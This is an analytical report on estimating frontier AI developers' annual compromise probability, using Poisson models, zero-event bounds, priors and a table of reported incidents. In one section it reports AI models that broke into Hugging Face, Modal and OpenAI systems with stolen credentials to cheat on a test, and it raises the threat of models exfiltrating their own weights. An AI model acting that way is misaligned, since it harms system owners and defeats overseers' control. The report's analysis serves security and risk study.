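# Estimating how often frontier AI developers are compromised, from sparse, censored and heavy-tailed data

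## What is an annual compromise probability, and how is it estimated from counts?

A company's annual compromise probability is the chance that an intruder gains access to its systems or assets at least once in a given year. Insurers and engineers calculate similar figures for burglaries, fires and pump failures, usually from long records. Such a record barely exists for frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it noted other reported breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

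Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate about 750 words once someone has the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could also remove the model's safeguards, many of which are stored in the weights, and redistribute the modified model.

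### Who needs the number

Setting security requirements for AI developers means weighing the cost of protection against the risk of theft. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four arrangements, from government-enforced standards to self-regulation. In their assessment, government standards would give the most security and put the heaviest burden on industry. The choice depends largely on how great policymakers think the risk is, and there is little precedent for judging it. The same researchers reviewed seven existing US security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power and health care, and found too little public data to say which produced the best security.

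The size of the probability can determine whether a protective measure is worth its cost. Suppose a theft would cost $1 billion and a measure costs $20 million a year. The measure pays for itself only if it prevents at least 0.02 thefts a year on average. If a developer would otherwise suffer 0.1 thefts a year, stopping one in five is enough. If it would otherwise suffer 0.01 a year, even a measure that stopped every theft would cost more than it saved.

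Developers mostly express their security commitments in other terms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that call for stronger protection of weights as models approach dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for some of the most capable systems. SL4 is the fourth of RAND's five security levels. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3, which should keep out criminal groups but not skilled state hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

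A security level describes which attackers a developer can withstand, but it is not a probability because it doesn't include how often those attackers try. Promises made in words rather than numbers are even harder to compare. One developer promised to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored it 0% for quantitative security thresholds.

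US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of flight. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites this limit in arguing for numerical estimates of AI risk. Its method breaks risk down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. Multiplying the first three gives the yearly rate of successful attacks. For example, ten attackers making five attempts each, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, would produce 0.5 compromises a year. For AI developers, nobody outside a few companies and intelligence agencies has good figures for any of these quantities, so the alternative is to count compromises directly.

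### Counting events over firm-years

A count of compromises means little unless we know how many firms were observed and for how long. We measure this in firm-years, where one firm-year is one firm observed for one year. The stylised example used throughout has five developers, each observed for four years, with no known theft of model weights by outsiders. That gives 20 firm-years and zero known events. A known event is a compromise that someone has discovered and that the analyst can learn about.

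The rate, written λ (lambda), is the expected number of compromises per firm-year. To connect the rate with a count, statisticians usually start from the Poisson process, a model of events scattered at random through time. Under this model events occur one at a time, the rate stays constant, and an event in one period does not alter the chance of an event in another. If E is the number of firm-years, the expected count is λE, and the probability of exactly k events is

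P(k events) = (λE)^k × exp(−λE) / k!

Here exp(−λE) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −λE, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). If the true rate were 0.05, the expected count over 20 firm-years would be 1. The formula then gives a 37% chance of no compromises, 37% of exactly one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more. An industry with a real theft problem could therefore easily go four years without a compromise.

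The analyst knows the count k but not the rate λ, and so calculates how probable the observed count would be under each possible rate. This probability, as a function of λ, is called the likelihood. Nuclear engineers have long worked this way, and the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) sets out the methods. A training example from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has one loss of off-site power in 9.2 operating years. The probability of exactly one event in that time is 15% if the rate is 0.02 per year, 37% if it is 0.109, and 5% if it is 0.5. The likelihood is highest at 1/9.2, or about 0.109 per year. In general, the rate with the highest likelihood is k/E.

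That rule is unreliable when the count is zero. The NRC example also includes a component with no failures in 146 running hours. Dividing 0 by 146 gives a failure rate of zero, but 146 hours without a failure doesn't show that the component will never fail. The same division gives a theft rate of zero for the five developers.

### From a rate to an annual probability

A rate of 0.5 per firm-year does not mean a 50% chance of compromise each year. Setting k to 0 and E to 1 in the Poisson formula gives exp(−λ) as the chance of a year without any compromise, so

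annual probability = 1 − exp(−λ)

A rate of λ = 0.5 compromises per firm-year gives an annual compromise probability of 39% rather than 50%, because some years contain more than one compromise. Out of 1,000 firm-years at this rate, about 607 would have no compromises, 303 would have exactly one and 90 would have two or more. The total is still 500 compromises, but they fall in only 393 firm-years. An annual probability of 50% requires a rate of 0.69.

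The exponential comes from dividing the year into short slices. With twelve months and a 0.5/12 chance of compromise in each, the probability of a year without a compromise is (1 − 0.5/12)^12, or 60.0%. With daily slices it is 60.6%, and as the slices get shorter it approaches exp(−0.5), or 60.7%.

The gap between rate and probability matters mainly when events are common. Confusing the risk to one firm with the risk to the whole group matters however rare compromises are. The last column below assumes that the five firms face the same rate and suffer compromises independently.

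| Rate per firm-year | Annual probability, one firm | Chance that at least one of five firms suffers a compromise in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 91.8% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 99.3% |

The middle column is for a single developer setting its own security budget, and the right-hand column is for a government worried about any frontier model reaching a rival state.

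### Priors, posteriors and intervals

Bayesian statistics can avoid the estimate of zero. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each possible rate is before seeing the count. The analyst then multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. This gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each rate is after seeing the count.

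A deliberately crude prior for the five developers gives equal probability to two rates, 0.02 and 0.2 thefts per firm-year. The chance of no thefts in 20 firm-years is exp(−0.4), or 67%, at the lower rate and exp(−4), or 1.8%, at the higher rate. The clean record therefore favours the lower rate by about 37 to 1 and raises its probability from 50% to 97%. The average of the annual probabilities for the two rates, weighted by the posterior, is 2.4%. An analyst who started out 90% sure of the higher rate would still give it a probability of 20% after seeing the same record.

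In practice, priors usually cover a continuous range of values. The NRC example uses a gamma distribution, which covers positive values, with parameters 1.32 and 1,137 hours. This is roughly equivalent to having seen 1.32 failures in 1,137 hours of operation. Updating the prior with 146 more hours and no failures adds only to the hours, giving 1.32 failures in 1,283 hours. The average failure rate drops by about 11%, from 0.00116 to 0.00103 per hour, and stays well above zero.

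A single best estimate doesn't show how uncertain it is, so statisticians also report intervals. For one event in 9.2 years, the standard 90% confidence interval runs from 0.006 to 0.52 events per year, a range of more than ninetyfold. The 90% means that if analysts used the same method on many separate sets of data, at least 90% of their intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread it as a 90% chance that this particular interval contains the rate.

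A credible interval does have that meaning, but it requires a prior. If the analyst treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand, the 90% credible interval for the same data runs from 0.039 to 0.52. The two intervals have the same upper end, but their lower ends differ by a factor of seven. With so few events, the choice of method can affect the interval as much as the data do.

### Why an event may be absent from the data

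For some firms, observation ends before any compromise has happened, so we know only that the time to their first compromise is longer than the time observed. Statisticians call this right censoring. It is easy to handle in the Poisson model because each firm contributes the time for which it was observed. A developer observed for four years without a compromise contributes a factor of exp(−4λ) to the likelihood. Five such developers together contribute exp(−20λ), which is the likelihood of zero events in 20 firm-years.

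Right truncation is more troublesome. It occurs when an event enters the data only if someone has reported it by the day the analyst looks. For example, if a theft in a developer's fourth year comes to light two years later, a four-year record won't contain even an incomplete entry for it. Recent years therefore look safer than they were. The thefts that take longest to come to light are the most likely to be missing, so the delay before discovery also looks shorter than it is.

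Other events, such as a theft that no one ever detects, will be missing from the count however long we wait. Waiting corrects only for truncation, where reports are late but eventually arrive.

In the running example, the counts are the same for a developer that has had no theft, one that will discover a past theft next year and one that will never discover its theft. Each adds four firm-years and no known events.

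### Where the simple model fails

The calculation for the five developers rests on assumptions that later sections relax. It assumes a single definition of compromise. RAND noted that by 2024 at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked irretrievably, so the record might not be empty if the definition included every kind of leak. The 20 firm-years also depend on a judgement about when each company became a frontier developer. *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment*, a review of methods for engineers, notes that analysts may not know the exposure time accurately.

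The model also assumes that compromises are independent. An attacker who breaks into a shared supplier may reach several developers in one campaign, in which case five firms provide less evidence than five independent trials would. The model further assumes that every compromise is discovered, and discovered promptly. When either assumption fails, the estimate tends to be too low because the count includes only known compromises.

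The last assumption is that the rate is constant. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate had doubled every year, from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. The four-year average would be 0.075, which corresponds to an annual probability of 7%. If the doubling continued, the probability for the fifth year would be 27%.

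## What counts as a compromise of an AI developer?

As of early December 2026, no outsider is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. But intruders have read OpenAI's internal messages, taken credentials from its code repositories and used an Anthropic model that the company had offered only to selected organisations. An analyst could therefore start from a count of zero or eight, depending on what counts as a compromise. Crime surveys have a similar problem, because rewording a question can change the measured rate of victimisation.

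### What intruders reach, and how

A definition must specify which assets matter. In November 2025 an attacker exported data about OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed web traffic for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data may have included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no passwords or chats. A criminal could use the data to write convincing fake emails, but it would not help anyone build or run a model.

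Stolen credentials are harder to classify because their value depends on what they give access to. In May 2026, malware hidden in TanStack, an open-source software library, reached two OpenAI employees' devices. It took "limited credential material" from internal code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Those repositories also held the certificates used to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. The company found no misuse of the credentials and no sign that its intellectual property had been affected. If it later emerged that someone had used the credentials to copy a model, the analyst should reclassify the May event as a theft of weights and not add a second compromise.

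A developer can also take much of a model's value without copying its weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. These campaigns count as compromises if the definition covers lost capabilities and not just weights, but the analyst then has to decide whether to count the six accused firms or the four model families.

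A developer can also be compromised through a supplier. After the Mixpanel theft, OpenAI wrote, "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems." That is accurate, but the data concerned OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI had chosen the supplier. It is more useful to attribute a compromise to the developer whose asset was affected, wherever that asset was held. Otherwise, the theft of a developer's weights from a rented data centre would not count as a compromise of that developer.

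A definition limited to break-ins would miss cases where a developer loses control of assets that it had given people permission to access. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, had permission to read confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, and copied them. A US jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta was sharing with approved researchers, appeared online for anyone to download.

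Some exposures are accidents that involve no intruder. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including details of a forthcoming model. A month later, OpenAI accidentally made several unreleased models available in Codex, its coding app, according to The Information. An accident could be as damaging as a theft if it exposed weights. But the frequency of accidents depends on how often employees make mistakes, not on how often attackers try, so it should be estimated separately. The counts below exclude these accidents.

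### Whose account to believe

The TanStack malware also reached Mistral, a French AI developer, but accounts of the incident conflict. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) reports one affected developer device and tampered versions of the company's software packages, but no impact on its "global infrastructure". TeamPCP, the hacking group behind the attack, advertised five gigabytes of Mistral's internal repositories and source code for up to $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that Mistral confirmed the compromise of a code management system but said the data did not come from its core repositories.

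Each side has an interest in its own version, because the thieves want a buyer and the company wants to keep its customers. An analyst who accepts only what the company confirms would record unauthorised access, while one who trusts the thieves would also record the theft of core source code. Incident databases don't necessarily resolve the disagreement. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, a database entry with AI-generated text, presents the theft of 450 repositories as fact.

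A company's own investigation can also be inconclusive. On 31 March 2026, a tampered version of Axios, another widely used software library, ran inside the automated process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. The process had access to a signing certificate. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concluded from the timing and order of the steps that the malware had probably not taken the certificate. The company replaced it anyway, which was a sensible precaution, but counting every such precaution as a theft would overestimate the rate. One way to account for the uncertainty is to record the probability of theft. If the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the certificate was stolen, the case adds 0.2 to the expected number of thefts.

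Late disclosure causes a different error. Hackers got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details about its technologies. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023, but the public learned of the breach from the *New York Times* in July 2024, as Fortune (2024) recounts. Anyone who compiled a list of incidents during those 15 months would have left it out, although OpenAI already knew about it.

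The opposite mistake is to count one event twice. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. They had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group had guessed the model's location using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

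In August, Anthropic disclosed that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and had used it to run Mythos and other models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April, and that Mythos had been accessible for roughly two weeks. Anthropic said nobody had taken weights or customer data. The month, the model and the use of contractors all match the earlier reports, so the disclosure and those reports probably describe the same event, and counting them separately would double Anthropic's total.

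A count of incidents can depend on how its source defines "incident". The OECD database classes the Mistral case as an incident because harm had already happened. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* classes the Mythos case as a hazard because the access had not yet led to harm. Counting only the database's incidents would therefore include Mistral and leave out Anthropic.

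A single campaign can also compromise several firms, so the count depends on the unit. TeamPCP released 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages on 11 May, and more than 170 packages from various publishers were compromised that day, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. Among AI developers, this was one campaign with two victims and three infected devices. A rate per firm-year should count it as two compromises, one for each firm, but because both came from the same campaign, they are not independent evidence of how often attackers strike.

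### When the intruder is an AI model

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to look for information that would let them cheat on a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said OpenAI had no malicious intent.

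Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the models had also got into a customer's account at Modal, a cloud computing company. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that they eventually ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and entered OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets such as credentials.

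A simple test for a compromise is whether the system's owner had allowed the access. It works for both human and AI intruders, without having to settle whether a model can have intentions. By that test, Hugging Face was compromised, and so was Modal's customer. Requiring a person or organisation that meant to break in would exclude the Hugging Face incident, which seems wrong because an intruder was running code on its servers without permission. But Hugging Face and Modal do not build frontier models, so neither case belongs in a count of frontier developers.

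OpenAI belongs in the count, though its case is less clear. The models reached secrets they had no permission to access, which suggests that a capable human attacker might have reached them too. But OpenAI was running the models itself, so the event is weak evidence of how often outsiders try to get in. A study of whether OpenAI's defences hold should include it, but an estimate of the threat from foreign spies should probably leave it out.

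Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An outside company's test environment had mistakenly given the models internet access. These were intrusions by a developer's models into other people's systems, so they don't count towards the rate at which Anthropic itself is compromised. But a search of news reports for "Anthropic" and "unauthorised access" would return them alongside the Mythos case.

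A harder case, not yet seen in public, is a model copying its own weights to an outside server. The developer would lose control of the weights just as in a theft, but a definition that requires an outside thief would not cover this. Anthropic now treats the danger of its own models breaking out of its systems as an addition to the usual risk of theft, and an analyst can likewise estimate the two rates separately.

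### Who belongs in the cohort

The cohort is the set of firms whose time and compromises the analyst counts. RAND defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. Membership in the cohort changes under this definition, because a company can reach the frontier one year and fall behind the next. The analyst should count a company's firm-years only while it is at the frontier.

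Large companies pose another difficulty. Microsoft builds AI models, but it also runs email services and owns GitHub, where programmers store and share code. In May 2026 intruders breached GitHub's internal repositories, and CPO Magazine traced the breach to a tampered extension for a programming tool. If the cohort includes all of Microsoft, this breach counts, and so do attacks on its businesses unrelated to AI. Comparing Microsoft with a small company such as Anthropic would then mean little. It makes more sense to count only compromises of the parts of a company that build, store or run frontier models.

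Suppliers are not part of the cohort, but an attack on one may still compromise a developer. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported two intrusions at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. The thieves took billing information, credentials and datasets. Fireworks is not a frontier developer, so its own losses do not count. If the stolen data had included a frontier developer's weights, the theft would count as a compromise of that developer.

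The analyst should choose the cohort before looking at the incidents. Otherwise, the analyst may add a firm such as Mistral, which few people would put among the three or four most advanced developers, only because it had an incident. Adding firms for that reason makes the estimated rate too high, because each one brings at least one compromise while similar firms with clean records stay out.

The counts below therefore use two cohorts, observed over the 47 months from 1 January 2023 to 30 November 2026. The narrow cohort is OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI operations, for a total of 141 months, or 11.75 firm-years. The wide cohort adds Meta's AI operations for the full period and Mistral for the 44 months since its founding in April 2023, bringing the total to 232 months, or 19.3 firm-years. The wide cohort has the bias just described, because it includes Mistral but not xAI or the leading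 Chinese developers. Its total is close to the 20 firm-years of the stylised example, but that example does not describe these five companies.

An event's date is the day access began. Ding started copying Google's files in May 2022 and continued into 2023, so the case falls outside the period. Using the date of the last copy instead would include it.

### Three definitions and their counts

The table applies three definitions to the known events:

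- **Any access:** someone, or an AI model, reaches a developer's data or systems without permission, including data that a supplier holds.
- **Core IP:** someone copies or passes on a developer's research secrets, source code or model weights without permission.
- **Frontier weights:** an outsider with no authorised access copies the weights of a frontier model.

"Arguable" marks cases that a reasonable analyst could classify either way.

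| Access began | Became public | What happened | Main source | Any access | Core IP | Frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2023 | July 2024 | Hackers entered OpenAI's internal messaging | Fortune | Yes | Arguable | No |
| March 2023 | March 2023 | Meta's LLaMA weights appeared online | Press reports | Yes | Arguable | No |
| November 2025 | November 2025 | An attacker took OpenAI customer data from Mixpanel | OpenAI | Yes | No | No |
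| March 2026 | April 2026 | Axios malware ran in OpenAI's app-signing process | OpenAI | Arguable | No | No |
| April 2026 | April 2026 | Outsiders used Anthropic's Mythos | Bloomberg | Yes | No | No |
| May 2026 | May 2026 | TanStack malware took OpenAI credentials | OpenAI | Yes | No | No |
| May 2026 | May 2026 | TanStack malware reached Mistral, and thieves offered source code for sale | Mistral AI | Yes | Arguable | No |
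| July 2026 | August 2026 | OpenAI's own models entered its systems | International Business Times | Arguable | No | No |

The lower figure in each range below leaves out the arguable cases, and the higher figure includes them.

| Definition | Narrow cohort (11.75 firm-years) | Wide cohort (19.3 firm-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Any access | 4 to 6 | 6 to 8 |
| Core IP | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Frontier weights | 0 | 0 |

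Under the broadest definition, the wide cohort has a rate of 0.31 to 0.41 compromises per firm-year, or an annual probability of 27% to 34%. For core intellectual property, the rate is between zero and 0.16. For frontier weights, the same calculation gives zero, which is not a usable estimate.

Small changes in wording would change these numbers. Counting campaigns instead of victims would merge the two TanStack cases and lower the broadest count to between five and seven. If the third definition dropped the words "an outsider with no authorised access", and the analyst regarded LLaMA as a frontier model, the count of stolen weights would rise from zero to one, and the first estimate of the rate would rise from zero to 0.05 per firm-year.

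All the counts are minimums because they include only known events, and they partly reflect how much each company discloses. OpenAI accounts for three of the six clear cases, but it also published a detailed statement about the Axios malware, which it believes stole nothing. A company with the same security that disclosed less would have fewer known events.

### What the law requires developers to report

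Legal reporting duties could give analysts a shared definition of compromise and a more complete record of incidents, but the four relevant sets of rules differ on nearly every point.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury, and certain other safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in an emergency | Yes, since January 2026 |
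| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Closely follows California's list | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No, it takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including the removal of its weights by an intruder or by the model itself | 5 days after the company becomes aware of it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, for companies that have signed the voluntary code |
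| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that is material, meaning important to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that it is material | The public | Yes, since December 2023, for companies that report to the securities regulator |

If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and quietly used them for its own research, most people would call this the central case of a compromise. California's rule would not require a report, because the theft had not killed or injured anyone. New York's rule would not require one either. None of the eight incidents in the table above is known to have hurt anyone, so none would have met California's condition for weights.

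The EU code comes much closer to what an analyst needs. It covers the theft of weights even if no one is hurt, as well as a model copying itself out of the developer's systems. But signing is voluntary, and Meta has refused. The binding law behind the code, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents but sets no deadline in days. These reports go to officials, so a theft reported to the AI Office may still be missing from every public count and unknown to outside analysts. California will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

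Securities disclosures are public, but they depend on the company's judgement of what matters to investors. A company the size of Google might judge a stolen customer list too small to disclose. The US Attorney General can also delay a disclosure that would endanger national security, and might well do so if a foreign government stole a frontier model.

Private companies have no such duty, which is one reason OpenAI could keep the 2023 intrusion to itself for so long. But Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Files for Potentially the Biggest IPO Ever* (2026) reported, and it will have to disclose material incidents once its registration takes effect. If Anthropic's known compromises then increase, some of the increase may come from the new duty.

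## What does a record with no known thefts show, and how much does the prior matter?

A clean record is strong evidence against high theft rates but weak evidence against low ones. If each of the five developers in the running example suffered a theft every two years on average, the chance of no thefts in 20 firm-years would be about 1 in 22,000. At 0.01 thefts per firm-year the chance is 82%, and at 0.001 it is 98%, so the record does little to distinguish those two rates. To choose between them, an analyst needs other information, which enters through the prior.

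### The rule of three

Statisticians usually summarise what a clean record rules out with an upper bound. They look for the rate at which so clean a record would be a 1-in-20 surprise. The chance of no thefts in E firm-years is exp(−λE), so the bound solves

exp(−λE) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / E = 2.996 / E, or roughly 3/E

This is the rule of three. With 20 firm-years, the bound is 0.15 thefts per firm-year, which corresponds to an annual probability of about 14% for one developer and 53% for at least one of the five. The narrow cohort of real companies has 11.75 firm-years, so its bound is higher, at 0.25 per firm-year, or 23% a year for one developer. Both bounds assume that any theft would have become known, an assumption that a later section drops.

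Doctors use the same rule with patients in place of firm-years. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. With fewer patients, the approximation is slightly too high. The exact bound for n patients solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives 13.9% for 20 patients, while 3/n gives 15%. This exact bound matches the one on developers' annual probability of theft because 1 − p and exp(−λ) both express the chance of a year without a theft.

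The 5% is a convention. A 90% bound would be 2.3/E, or 0.115 for the developers, and a 99% bound would be 4.6/E, or 0.23. Statistical software can also report a different bound under the same 95% label. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the company's Prism program normally leaves 2.5% at each end of a 95% interval. When the count is zero, nothing lies below the lower end, so the interval has 97.5% confidence, and its upper end for the developers would be 0.18 instead of 0.15.

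Showing that a probability is small takes a very long record. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates how many consecutive trials without an event an analyst needs to say, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below a chosen level. For 1%, the number is 299. If each trial is one developer-year, five developers would need 60 years without a theft to show that their annual probability is below 1%, and about 12 years to show that it is below 5%. Even if the true annual probability were 0.5%, the chance of 299 developer-years without a theft would be only 22%.

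### Misreadings of the bound

The rate of 0.15 is an upper bound. The developers' record is 20 times less likely at that rate than at a rate close to zero, which is why the analyst sets the bound there. Reporting 0.15 as the theft rate would mistake the highest rate consistent with the record for the best estimate.

As with any confidence interval, the bound also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.15. A Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally plausible gives 0.15 too. According to *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes at the limit of the detector*, a paper on searches for gravitational waves, this agreement is a numerical accident of this particular likelihood and the two kinds of bound generally differ, though many people take the agreement as proof that the two readings are the same.

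The rule of three does not cap the number of future thefts. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, describe it as a warning that three events could quite possibly occur among the next n patients even if none occurred among the first n. That warning is sound, but some users have treated it as a limit. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that the 3 applies to the expected number of events, not the actual number. If the developers' true rate were exactly 0.15 thefts per firm-year, the expected number over the next 20 firm-years would be three, but there would be a 35% chance of four or more.

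A limit on the number of future thefts has to allow for uncertainty about the rate as well as for luck. If all rates were equally plausible to begin with, the chance of no thefts in the next 20 firm-years is 50%, the chance of exactly one is 25%, and each further theft halves the chance again. The chance of two or fewer is therefore 87.5%, and the chance of three or fewer is 93.75%. Tuyl and colleagues report these two confidence levels for the misused rule. They suggest a "Rule of Four" for future events, and the chance of four or fewer is 96.9%.

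Analysts can also overstate risk by adding upper bounds together. Suppose one team studies thefts through the network, another studies thefts by people with physical access, and both find none in the same 20 firm-years. Each team reports a bound of 0.15, and the two add up to 0.30. But the combined record also has no thefts in 20 firm-years, so the bound on the total is still 0.15. At a rate of 0.30, the chance of such a record would be 0.25%, far below the 5% that either team intended. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this compounding of pessimism and the related mistake of using the rule of three for events that have never happened but ordinary frequencies for events that have. If the five developers had suffered two thefts of source code and none of weights, that mixture would give 0.10 for source code and 0.15 for weights, so weight theft would look more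 common even though it had never happened.

### Choosing the window afterwards

The rule of three is valid only if the analyst chose the 20 firm-years without looking at when thefts occurred. Suppose the five developers had a 12-year history and a true rate of 0.15 thefts per firm-year. Each four-year block would have a 5% chance of containing no thefts, but the chance that at least one of the three blocks contained none would be 14%. An analyst who picked out a theft-free block and applied the rule would wrongly reject the true rate nearly three times as often as a 95% bound should. Dropping a developer from the list once it has had a theft is worse, because the remaining record then contains no thefts whatever the true rate.

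The bias can also run the other way, making the estimated rate too high. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, consider records that begin with the first known event, such as a list of great pandemics that starts with the Antonine Plague because nobody knows how good the earlier records were. They leave the first event out of the count because it was bound to be in the list and so contributes no information about the rate. The same problem could easily arise with stolen weights. If a theft in 2027 prompts someone to start a database, and the next 20 firm-years are clean, dividing one theft by 20 gives a rate of 0.05 per firm-year, but the correct count for that period is zero because the theft came before it.

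Including years before a developer's models were worth stealing can also make the bound misleadingly low. If each developer had existed for four such years, including them would double the exposure to 40 firm-years and halve the bound to 0.075, but those years contain almost no evidence about the period when thieves had a reason to try. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on forecasting, recommends starting the clock when the event first becomes substantially more likely, just as one would count a building's years without collapse only from its completion. If several start dates are plausible, the essay suggests averaging the answers. For AI developers, a reasonable start date would be the release of a company's first model above a set level of capability, as long as the analyst chose the level before looking at the incidents.

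### Combining a prior with the count

The gamma distribution, which the nuclear engineers used for their component with no failures, makes the Bayesian calculation simple. Its density has the same mathematical shape as the Poisson likelihood, so multiplying them only requires adding exponents:

prior ∝ λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ)

likelihood ∝ λ^k × exp(−Eλ)

posterior ∝ λ^(a+k−1) × exp(−(b+E)λ)

(The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".) A Gamma(*a*, *b*) prior therefore becomes a Gamma(*a* + *k*, *b* + *E*) posterior after *k* thefts in *E* firm-years. As in the engineers' example, the prior acts as an imaginary record, here with *a* thefts in *b* firm-years. The average rate changes from *a*/*b* to (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *E*).

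To get a probability for the coming year, the analyst averages over all the rates in the posterior. The chance of at least one theft in the next t firm-years is

1 − ((b + E) / (b + E + t))^(a+k)

With no thefts, the average rate is a/(b + E), where a is the number of imaginary thefts. Doubling a therefore doubles the estimate, which is why the choice of prior matters much more here than in most statistical work.

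### Three default priors and three answers

Analysts who want to keep their own opinions out of the calculation often use a default prior, which comes from a formal rule. The three most common default priors give very different results for the developers.

| Default prior | Posterior | Average rate | 95% bound on the rate | Chance of theft next year, one developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Gamma(1, 20) | 0.050 | 0.150 | 4.8% |
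| Jeffreys, 1/√λ | Gamma(0.5, 20) | 0.025 | 0.096 | 2.4% |
| 1/λ | None | None | None | None |

The uniform prior gives every theft rate equal weight, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary theft and no observation time to the record. Its apparent neutrality depends on the scale the analyst chooses, because giving equal weight to every value of the square root of the rate produces a different prior.

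The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that avoids this dependence by giving the same posterior whether the analyst works with the rate, its square root or the average time between thefts. For Poisson counts, the rule gives equal weight to every value of the square root of the rate, because the data are about equally precise everywhere on that scale. *Constrained Noninformative Priors* (Atwood, 1994) describes the resulting prior as half an event in no time, which is why the estimate is half as large as the uniform prior's.

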